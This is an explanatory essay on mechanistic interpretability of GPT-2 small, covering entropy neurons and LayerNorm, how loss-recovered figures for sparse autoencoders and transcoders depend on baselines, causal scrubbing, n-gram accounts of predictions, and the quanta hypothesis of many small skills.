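About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small came through the LayerNorm scale, compared with 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Direct logit attribution holds the scale fixed, so it would miss most of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small. For 100 random neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference.

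Neuron 11.2378 shows this hedging on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the second copy, the model becomes very confident and the neuron's average activation changes. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, entropy fell by up to 70%. The signal appears to come from induction heads. Forcing Head 5.1 to attend only to the first position significantly reduced the neuron's activation. Also doing this to Heads 5.5 and 6.9 brought the activation close to its first-copy level.

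The six neurons don't all change entropy in the same direction. Limiting neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 in the same way slightly raised entropy. Gurnee and colleagues had also found a pair of neurons with opposite effects in a retrained copy of GPT-2 small, and cases where increasing an entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy. They warned that the true mechanism might be more complicated.

Dropout may be part of why the output step barely uses some directions. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training included dropout. The version with dropout had about ten directions with noticeably less effect on the logits. They suggest that this makes entropy neurons more likely to form, but one pair of models is limited evidence.

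### What happened to these neurons after removal

Baroni and colleagues found the same entropy neurons in the models without LayerNorm. The neurons still wrote long vectors to directions that hardly affect the logits, but ablating them had almost no effect on the loss. This strongly supports the account by Stolfo and colleagues, since the neurons lost their effect when the LayerNorm scale they act through became constant. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also weakened their effect but did not eliminate it.

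The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons may account for much of the extra confidence in GPT-2 small. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly as much as before the ablation, so losing these neurons explains very little of the increase in loss.

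Kanavalau and colleagues identify another possible cause of the overconfidence. With a final LayerNorm, doubling the last residual vector leaves the logits unchanged, so training can't lower the loss by making that vector longer. Without the LayerNorm, once the correct token has the highest logit, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss further. They observed this growth in small models, and a penalty that kept the vector near a fixed length largely stopped it. Baroni and colleagues' penalty only kept tokens' scales close to one another, so all of them could still grow together. In April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

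Entropy neurons aren't the only influence on confidence in models with LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons, including some in GPT-2 small, that directly change the logits to move predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in other language models stay much the same when further training changes a model's confidence, so they can't explain that change.

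### What passes through the scale

No one has measured how much of the original GPT-2 small's computation works through changes in the LayerNorm scale. The 49% error is for the direct effects of heads at the final LayerNorm, and the 80% share is for a few neurons in the last layer. Neither figure covers the 24 earlier LayerNorms, where a change in scale affects the heads and neurons that follow.

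For example, a component could make a head less selective by writing a long vector that otherwise wouldn't affect the head. The vector would increase σ, shrinking the part of the head's query that depends on the current token without changing the query bias. The bias favours the first position, so the head might then attend there more. This follows from the formulas, but no one has shown that GPT-2 small uses this mechanism.

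A researcher could extend Stolfo and colleagues' test to the whole model by ablating each of the 144 heads and 36,864 neurons twice on ordinary text, once normally and once with every later LayerNorm scale held at its recorded value. Comparing the changes in loss would show which components depend on the scale and at which layers, without any fine-tuning. The results wouldn't add up to a single percentage for the model, because components can compensate for one another, but they would show where the fixed-scale shortcut is safe to use.

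## How much of the model's loss known mechanisms account for

No one appears to have published an overall figure for how much of GPT-2 small's loss the known mechanisms account for. Researchers have measured many percentages for single heads, layers and tasks, but adding them up wouldn't give that figure. For example, if two heads can each copy the right name, removing either one might raise the loss by only 0.1 nats, because the other still works, while removing both raises it by 1.0. Crediting each head with 0.1 would leave 0.8 nats of the increase unaccounted for.

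GPT-2 Small's loss of 3.3 nats is the error it still makes, so its mechanisms account only for the difference between 3.3 nats and the higher loss it would have without them. The size of that difference depends on how researchers remove the mechanisms. The share that known mechanisms account for depends on whether a good substitute network counts as an explanation, or only a description that a person can state.

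### The baseline behind the percentage

The usual measure is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substitute) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.3, and putting a transcoder in place of one MLP block raises it to 3.6. The percentage then depends on what happens when the block is ablated:

| Ablation | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
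| Output set to zero | 10 | 6.4 / 6.7 | 96% |
| Output set to its average | 4.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 75% |

Both rows use the same transcoder, which raises perplexity from 27 to 37. The zero baseline makes it look better because later layers never received a zero output from that block in training, so much of the damage from zeroing the output comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports recovery against both baselines for its SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

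Even the average is a generous baseline for SAEs on the residual stream. It gives every token the same vector, so nothing about the text reaches the later layers, and almost any substitute is a large improvement. A substitute can also score a high percentage without resembling the original. Suppose a much stronger model has a loss of 2.0 on some text, and zeroing its residual stream raises the loss to 13. Replacing the whole model with GPT-2 small, which has a loss of 3.12, would recover 90% of the loss without explaining anything about the stronger model.

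The percentage also weights every nat equally. Early in training, a model lowers its loss quickly by learning which tokens are common. The last few tenths of a nat take much more training and probably depend on many more mechanisms. A substitute could omit most of those mechanisms and still recover over 90% of the loss.

### How much training the substitute throws away

Another measure is how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. Suppose models trained with 1%, 10% and 100% of the original compute have losses of 4.1, 3.6 and 3.3. With the transcoder in the example, the model has a loss of 3.6, the same as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

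Gao and colleagues used this measure on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When one of their SAEs replaced the activations at a single point in the model, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites this result to show how much an SAE can reduce a model's performance.

The SAE might have preserved nearly all of GPT-4's mechanisms slightly inaccurately, or lost a few that many predictions depend on, so the 10% isn't the fraction of mechanisms it captured. The measure also requires smaller models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, which take a lot of compute to train. Publishing the intact, substitute and ablated losses takes no extra work and lets readers calculate whichever percentage they prefer.

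### SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small

The most complete set of losses for GPT-2 small comes from Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom trained 12 SAEs, each with about 25,000 features, on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Each one rewrites the residual stream as it enters one layer. The intact loss was 3.3 on this evaluation, which isn't directly comparable with the 3.12 given earlier, since loss varies with the choice and length of texts. The table shows six of the 12 SAEs, each inserted alone:

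| Stream entering layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65 | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 | 0.27 |

The residual stream entering layer 0 contains only embeddings, so it is the easiest to reconstruct. In the other rows, variance explained is a poor guide to how much an SAE raises the loss. The layer 11 SAE reproduces more of the variance than the layer 10 SAE but raises the loss more. Both leave out only a small part of the stream, and the increase in loss depends on how much the later layers use that part.

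Bloom first described these scores as fairly good. A reader objected in the comments on the release that 0.3 nats is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Bloom offered to call the scores good only in comparison with the team's earlier results. One commenter guessed that a similar gap probably applied to GPT-2, but said the comparison can't be exact. The two families use different data and tokenizers, the commenter noted, and OpenAI released no GPT-2 smaller than this one.

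Loss increases can still be roughly converted into equivalent cuts in parameters. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking a model from 117 million to 93 million parameters adds about 0.05 nats. If each further 0.05 required the same proportional cut, an increase of 0.15, which is typical of the middle layers, would correspond to losing half the parameters. An increase of 0.3 would correspond to keeping a quarter of them, while the Pythia comparison gives about a seventh.

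Another researcher tested the SAEs for layers 1 and 7 and got much higher losses than Bloom had. The loss for layer 1 was still very high after the researcher switched to OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used. Bloom reran the evaluation and got low losses again, and a third researcher's results were closer to Bloom's. Text length may explain the disagreement, since SAEs trained on short texts can fail badly at later positions, as the layer 0 SAE did beyond 128 tokens.

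An average increase in loss also doesn't show where the damage occurs. A commenter who had examined an SAE on one layer of GPT-2 small found that most texts had about the same loss as before, while a long tail had much higher loss. An increase of 0.15 nats could come from adding 3 nats to one token in 20 and leaving the rest unchanged. In another experiment from the discussion, a head attended to "Mary" and not "John" even when the researcher kept only the three strongest SAE features. The head needed more features to attend to "Mary" and not "Martha". Weak features may therefore matter mostly when the model has to distinguish similar things, which might explain why some cases are harder.

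Percentages make SAEs on attention outputs look misleadingly worse than Bloom's, because zeroing one attention layer may add little loss. The SAEs trained by Kissane and colleagues recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss added by zeroing one layer. If zeroing that layer adds only 0.05 nats, recovering 76% leaves an increase of 0.012 nats, far below any increase in Bloom's middle layers.

### Replacing many layers at once

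Explaining the whole model would mean using substitutes at every layer at once, and their errors can compound. The loss increases from Bloom's 12 SAEs, each used alone, add up to 1.67 nats. If using them all together raised the loss by that much, it would reach 4.97, and perplexity would rise from 27 to 144. The actual increase could be smaller if the SAEs all discard the same information, since it can be lost only once, or larger if each SAE receives distorted input unlike its training data. Bloom hadn't tried several SAEs together but had seen errors from earlier layers spread to later ones.

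Even a perfect result with 12 residual-stream SAEs would not explain the model's computation, because the SAEs only reconstruct the activations passed between layers, and the model's own heads and neurons still compute them. Transcoders come closer to explaining it because they replace the MLP blocks.

Goodfire has the best result for replacing all 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, a token accuracy of 59%. It used a cross-layer transcoder trained on 100 million tokens of web text, with an average of 79 features active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives a similar figure for the method, with the top prediction matching the original model's on about 50% of prompts from the Pile when every MLP block was replaced.

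Agreement on the top token can't be converted into loss. If a model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 30% and 29%, a tiny error can swap their order, which counts as a failure though it barely changes the loss. A fall in the true token's probability from 90% to 40% still counts as a success if that token stays first, even though the loss on it rises by 0.81 nats.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports actual losses, though for a model of biological data rather than GPT-2. It trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model adapted to predict cell types. The intact model's loss was 2.48. The loss rose to 4.63 with all the transcoders in place and to 12.67 with the MLPs removed. The transcoders recover 79% of the loss by the usual formula, but they raise perplexity from about 12 to about 103.

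To study one prompt, researchers often freeze the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales from the original run, then add back the transcoders' errors. Goodfire calls this a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one, which receives no corrections. The local version helps researchers trace how features affect one another on that prompt. But the corrections make its loss equal the original's however bad the transcoders are, so researchers need the full version to measure how much the transcoders capture.

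Shabalin and Piotrowski draw a related distinction between reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder reproduces each MLP output, and replacement, which is how closely the whole substituted model reproduces the original's predictions. They argue for judging transcoders by replacement, because a model that explains the original should work by itself and respond to changes as the original does. In their tests, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as some sparse sets of neurons, but substituting them changed the model's predictions substantially more.

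Replacing attention as well requires other kinds of substitute, because an ordinary transcoder treats each token separately and a head combines several. An earlier method, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), used SAEs together with MLP transcoders to trace GPT-2 small's circuits for brackets, induction and names. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder:

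- Query-key transcoders rebuild the queries and keys, and so determine where each head attends.
- Value transcoders rebuild the information that the heads move.
- MLP transcoders rebuild the output of each MLP block.

The query and key transcoders read the normalised stream and usually have 10 to 20 active features per token, with more in later layers. Small errors in the rebuilt attention scores can matter. If two tokens score 5 and 4, they get 73% and 27% of the attention, but an error that lowers the higher score to 4 splits it evenly.

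A full replacement of this kind would cover the attention and MLP blocks, which hold 68% of GPT-2 small's parameters. nuppal aims to take one behaviour and find the features that produce it. A substituted model could be good enough for this and still have a high loss on ordinary text.

### Whether a low loss should be required

Readers of Bloom's release also disagreed about how much the loss matters. One argued that a substitute needs a competitive loss only if the goal is to explain the model on all text. A substitute with a higher loss may still work well for explaining a narrow task, monitoring a model or detecting lies.

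The reply was that features that fail on ordinary text probably aren't the variables the model computes with. On a narrow enough set of inputs, almost any description works. With a single activation, a researcher can call the whole vector one feature and reproduce it perfectly, but that feature explains nothing about other inputs. A network has limited room for separate algorithms, so it must reuse general ones across tasks. If each task seems to need its own features, the researcher has probably missed what the tasks share.

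Defenders of narrow studies answered that the account of the name circuit had correctly predicted the effect of repeating the other name. They also doubted that models rely on a few general algorithms, and thought that even the strongest models might combine a huge number of crude rules. If so, researchers would have to describe a huge number of rules to build a substitute with a low loss, and a substitute that missed many of them could still be right about the rest.

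### From a substitute to an explanation

Even if a transcoder preserved the loss, people would still have to explain its features. Suppose averaging out all the MLP blocks raises the loss from 3.3 to 5.3. Researchers could then measure how much of those 2.0 nats different replacements preserve. All the losses here are invented:

| Replacement for the MLP blocks | Loss | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
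| Transcoders with all their features | 3.7 | 80% |
| Only features whose descriptions passed a test | 4.3 | 50% |
| The same features, with activations predicted from the descriptions | 4.8 | 25% |
| Only the steps in named mechanisms | 5.1 | 10% |

The 80% measures the quality of a substitute network. The 50% measures how much of the performance comes from features that people can describe, but the transcoder's weights still compute those features' activations. The 25% is stricter because the activations must come from the descriptions. The 10% counts only the performance that researchers can attribute to a mechanism such as comparing two years.

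Published results for GPT-2 small are mostly of the first kind. For its study of years, Goodfire selected at most 160 of its transcoder's 589,824 features, or 0.03%, and described a few of the clearest. Such descriptions need testing. One feature promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, even though the texts that activate it most suggest that it compares years.

The nearest result to the 25% row comes from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the repairable damage by simulating an ablated neuron from its description. That could be a smaller share of the total damage. If only 60% of the damage were repairable, for example, they would have repaired 44% of the total. Tigges and colleagues also simulated one neuron at a time, so the result doesn't show how errors would compound across a whole model.

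### Causal scrubbing

Measuring named mechanisms alone requires a way to run the model on nothing but a hypothesis. The swapping test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* can do this. In outline, it has four steps on ordinary text:

1. The researcher states which components matter for a prediction and what each one represents.
2. For each of these components, the researcher finds another text that agrees on that property and copies the activation from there. The same rule applies to the component's own inputs, back to the start of the model.
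3. Components that supposedly don't matter get activations from unrelated texts.
4. The researcher measures the loss on the original text and compares it with the intact loss.

Suppose an induction head's output at the second "Harry" in "Harry Potter met Harry" represents only which token followed the first "Harry".GPT-2 Small's loss should then not rise if that output is replaced with the head's output at the second "Mary" in "Mary Potter met Mary", because " Potter" follows the first name in both prompts. If the loss does rise, the output also carries something else that later components use, such as which name was repeated.

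The result can be expressed as loss recovered relative to a baseline where every activation comes from unrelated texts. This baseline is also generous, because the model then makes confident predictions based on the wrong text, which can be worse than guessing from token frequencies.

A score near 100% is also informative only if the hypothesis is specific enough to permit many swaps. If someone hypothesized that every component depends on the entire text so far, no other text would qualify for a swap. The loss would then stay the same, and the hypothesis would score 100% without explaining anything.

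Average loss can also hide failures. Suppose the intact model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% at one position and 25% at another, while the scrubbed model gives 25% and 50%. The average loss is the same, although both predictions changed. Comparing the two models' full probability distributions at each position would reveal the difference.

Redwood Research used the method on a model that checks whether brackets balance and on induction in a small language model. In the induction test, the broader of two explanations accounted for 89% of the loss. No one appears to have published a comparable test of GPT-2 small on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues tested a rule for Head 10.7 on such text and preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, but they measured only the direct effect of that one head and left the rest of the model intact.

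The result of scrubbing GPT-2 small today would depend heavily on how the test treated the parts that nobody has explained. Those parts include most of the MLP blocks, so if they received activations from unrelated texts, the model would probably fail. Even on the name task, ablating all eleven MLP blocks after the first made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. If the unexplained parts ran normally, the loss would stay close to 3.3, but mostly because those parts would still be contributing to the predictions.

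Neither result would bound the share of the loss that known mechanisms account for. The 59% from Goodfire's transcoder isn't an upper limit, because a better decomposition could preserve more of the predictions, and it isn't a lower limit, because most of the transcoder's features have no tested description.

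## The many rare predictions

GPT-2 small's average loss combines predictions that researchers can largely explain with ones that nobody has studied. It can also hide a group of inputs on which the model nearly always fails, such as the name prompts about "the keys". Sorting individual tokens by what could explain them gives more detail. An invented sentence serves as an example: "The Harlow report blamed the United States, but critics of the Harlow report said its authors were too tired to visit Warsaw, the capital of Poland."

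| Token to predict | Likely explanation | State of knowledge in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| " States" after " United" | Common word pair | A small set of weights, mostly in MLP 0, can reproduce such predictions |
| " report" after the second " Harlow" | Copying | Induction heads, tested mainly on repeated text |
| " were" after " authors" | Grammar | No traced circuit, though researchers have one for Llama 3.1 8B |
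| " Poland" after " capital of" | Fact | Probably not from the last MLP block; the source is unknown |
| " tired" after " too" | Nothing yet described | None |

These labels are guesses based on the text, and several may apply to one token. " were" often follows " authors", so word-pair statistics might be enough to predict it without grammar. Predicting " Poland" depends on a fact about Warsaw, but also on the pattern that a place name usually follows "the capital of". A researcher could test the labels by editing the sentence and rerunning the model. If copying explains the second " report", changing the first one to " study" should make the model predict " study". If grammar explains " were", the model should still give it a higher probability than " was" after "its authors, unlike the critic,". The share of tokens in each row is unknown because no published count of this kind for GPT-2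 small has been found.

The average loss is a poor substitute for such a count. Suppose the losses on the five tokens, in the order of the table, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 and 6.0 nats. The average is 1.7, and " tired" alone accounts for 71% of the total. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar imbalance in Pythia models. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with much higher losses, around 3.5 to 7 nats. A mechanism that works well leaves little loss, so the average mostly reflects tokens that the model has no good mechanism for predicting, or that no model could predict with confidence.

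### How far simple statistics go

The simplest account of a prediction is a count of which tokens followed the same few tokens in the training data. These short sequences are called n-grams. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how many predictions such counts could match. Each of his rules keeps some of the last few tokens, ignores others, and lets some stand for any token. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed exactly those words. Another allows any word between "the" and "dog", so it also counts "the brown dog". Each rule then gives token t the probability:

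R(t) = (number of times t follows the pattern) / (number of times the pattern occurs)

Nguyen trained one model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another on Wikipedia. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules. For each prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first.

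| Rules available | TinyStories, 160 million parameters | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At most the last token | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest recent sequence found in training, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of all 378, chosen afterwards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Even when the best rule and the model agree on the top token, the rest of their predictions differ substantially. On average, 27% of the rule's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the model's probabilities on TinyStories, and 39% on Wikipedia.

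For the bottom row, Nguyen also used the model's prediction to choose the rule, so he calls the rules descriptive rather than explanatory. A researcher could write one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty. One of them would always match the model's top choice, so the rules would score 100% without explaining anything. The middle row is a fairer test because it uses a rule fixed in advance, and its score is more than 20 points lower than the bottom row's for both models.

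Even a rule fixed in advance could match the model's output without describing how the model produced it. In one story, the model predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", where the text had "climb". The best rule, a full stop followed by any word and then "loved to", also predicted "play". The model might rely on that pattern, or it might have inferred from the whole story that Roxy is playful. Changing the earlier sentences would help distinguish these explanations, because the rule doesn't depend on them. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) makes the related point that a transformer's ability to represent n-gram statistics doesn't show that it learns them. In its experiments, transformers did worse than simple counting at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities.

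In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log-probability that various models, including retrained copies of GPT-2 small, give to the word that actually comes next. They used the word's overall frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance, but that peak came early in training, when the models' predictions followed word frequency most closely. The share explained then fell as the models improved, though it stayed above half. Michaelov and colleagues say that much remains to be understood "even in the smallest models".

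For OpenAI's own weights, the best evidence concerns word pairs. GPT-2 small's losses have a correlation of 0.624 with those of word-pair statistics, which corresponds to about 39% of the variance. Chang and Bergen searched the 84.9 million weights in its layers for a subset that could reproduce the word-pair losses, and found one of 0.9 million weights that did so with a correlation of 0.952. But the search could also find such subsets where training hadn't put them. When they randomised the layers of a retrained copy of GPT-2 small and kept its trained embeddings, the search still found a subset that reached 0.974, with no limit on the number of weights it could keep. They don't claim that the full model makes a word-pair prediction as a step towards its final one.

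### Ability as many small skills

Predictions like " tired" might each depend on something the model rarely needs. Michaud and colleagues proposed that much of what a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. The model has either learned a given skill or not, and its loss depends on which skills it has learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and training acquires the most useful first.
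3. The frequency with which predictions need each skill falls off as a power law.

If the k-th most used skill has frequency pₖ ∝ 1/k^(1+α), the hypothesis predicts how loss falls as models grow. Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is:

Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁ pₖ ≈ a + C/n^α

The sum is over the skills not yet learned, and C is a constant. Each skill is learned in one jump, but the average over thousands of jumps is a smooth curve. In the Pythia models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies α = 0.083, so the frequencies of the skills should fall as 1/k^1.083.

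Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for the skills themselves. A token's gradient lists how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly. If the same part of the network predicts two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside the embeddings, predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, and sorted them into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, but one contained many different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence.

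Cluster sizes fell roughly as 1/k^1.24 from the 100th largest cluster to the 1,000th. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so they consider an exponent of 1.24 compatible with 1.083.

### Explaining one behaviour at a time

The exponent makes a large difference to anyone who wants to explain a model skill by skill. Start with a simple case of 100,000 skills, where the k-th most used is needed in proportion to 1/k. The most used n skills then cover this share of all uses:

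(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000)

Dividing 5.19 by 12.09 gives 43% for the top 100 skills, and dividing 9.79 by 12.09 gives 81% for the top 10,000. The table compares these percentages with those for the two exponents from Pythia, assuming an unlimited number of skills.

| Skills explained, most used first | 1/k, 100,000 skills | 1/k^1.083, unlimited | 1/k^1.24, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
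| 100 | 43% | 35% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 46% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 56% | 90% |

In the simple case, every tenfold increase in work adds about 19 percentage points of coverage. A team that explained one skill a week would cover 43% of uses in two years, but would need 192 years to reach 81%. With the exponent of 1.24, the team would cover 71% in two years, so the uncertainty in the measurement makes a large difference to the forecast.

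Researchers also choose to study behaviours that are easy to score, such as picking between two names, rather than working from the most used skill to the least. In the simple case, a complete explanation of the 5,000th most used skill would cover only about one use in 60,000. A hundred skills chosen at random would cover only 0.1% of uses on average.

Automation could speed up this work. At the prices of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, labeling 100,000 skills would cost between $39,000 and $170,000. But a label explains much less than a traced circuit, and the agent would first need a list of the skills.

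### Whether the clusters are skills

The clustering method may not produce such a list. It assigns each token to one cluster, as if each prediction needed only one skill. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably unrealistic, because the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. The method also returns however many clusters the researcher asks for. When Michaud and colleagues tried it on an artificial task whose true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the clusters often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret.

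More seriously, Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier text, partly because the method had trouble grouping them in early experiments. Copying by induction heads is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, so a method that groups tokens by mechanism should group these easily. GPT-2 small would be a good model on which to repeat the test. Researchers could include copied tokens and tokens from the name and years tasks, then check whether the clusters match the known circuits.

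Other theories also predict the smooth fall in loss, so it isn't enough to decide between them either. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from how vocabulary and information grow with text length, without assuming separate skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks, but its model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

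The best recent evidence for learning in separate steps comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off again. The timing was similar across random seeds. The times of these drops roughly followed a power law and were enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

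These results show when a model learns to predict a token, but not how. One new mechanism could improve predictions of thousands of tokens at once, and two predictions that improve together could depend on unrelated mechanisms. The number of drops therefore can't be used as a count of skills.

### Whether skills share machinery

The arithmetic above counts every skill separately, but heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small help with repeated text, names and years, so explaining these heads once covers part of all three skills. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) build this kind of sharing into the hypothesis in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their version, the units are reusable computations, and a network tends to learn one sooner if more examples need it and if the network already has the computations it builds on. They trained a small transformer to turn numerals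 into English number names and identified candidate units from its training history. A model built from those units preserved much of the transformer's behaviour. Number names follow a compact set of rules, though, so ordinary text may not divide into units as neatly.

If skills share operations, researchers could have far less to explain, but most of the benefit might come late. Suppose every skill combines three operations from a common stock of 200. That allows 1.3 million combinations, more than enough for 100,000 skills, so researchers would have only 200 operations to explain. A skill stays unexplained until all three of its operations are understood. If researchers explained the operations in random order, the first 100 would therefore cover all three operations for only about 12% of the skills, and the first 180 for about 73%. Researchers would also have to work out how the operations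 combine in each skill.

Shared parts also make it harder to study one skill in isolation. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a smaller model that predicts only Python code. They removed the components that seemed to matter least for Python, then retrained the rest. Removing components at random worked about as well after a moderate amount of retraining. They therefore found no separate set of Python neurons, although a better method might find one. They leave open whether a model's general ability comes from many task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm.
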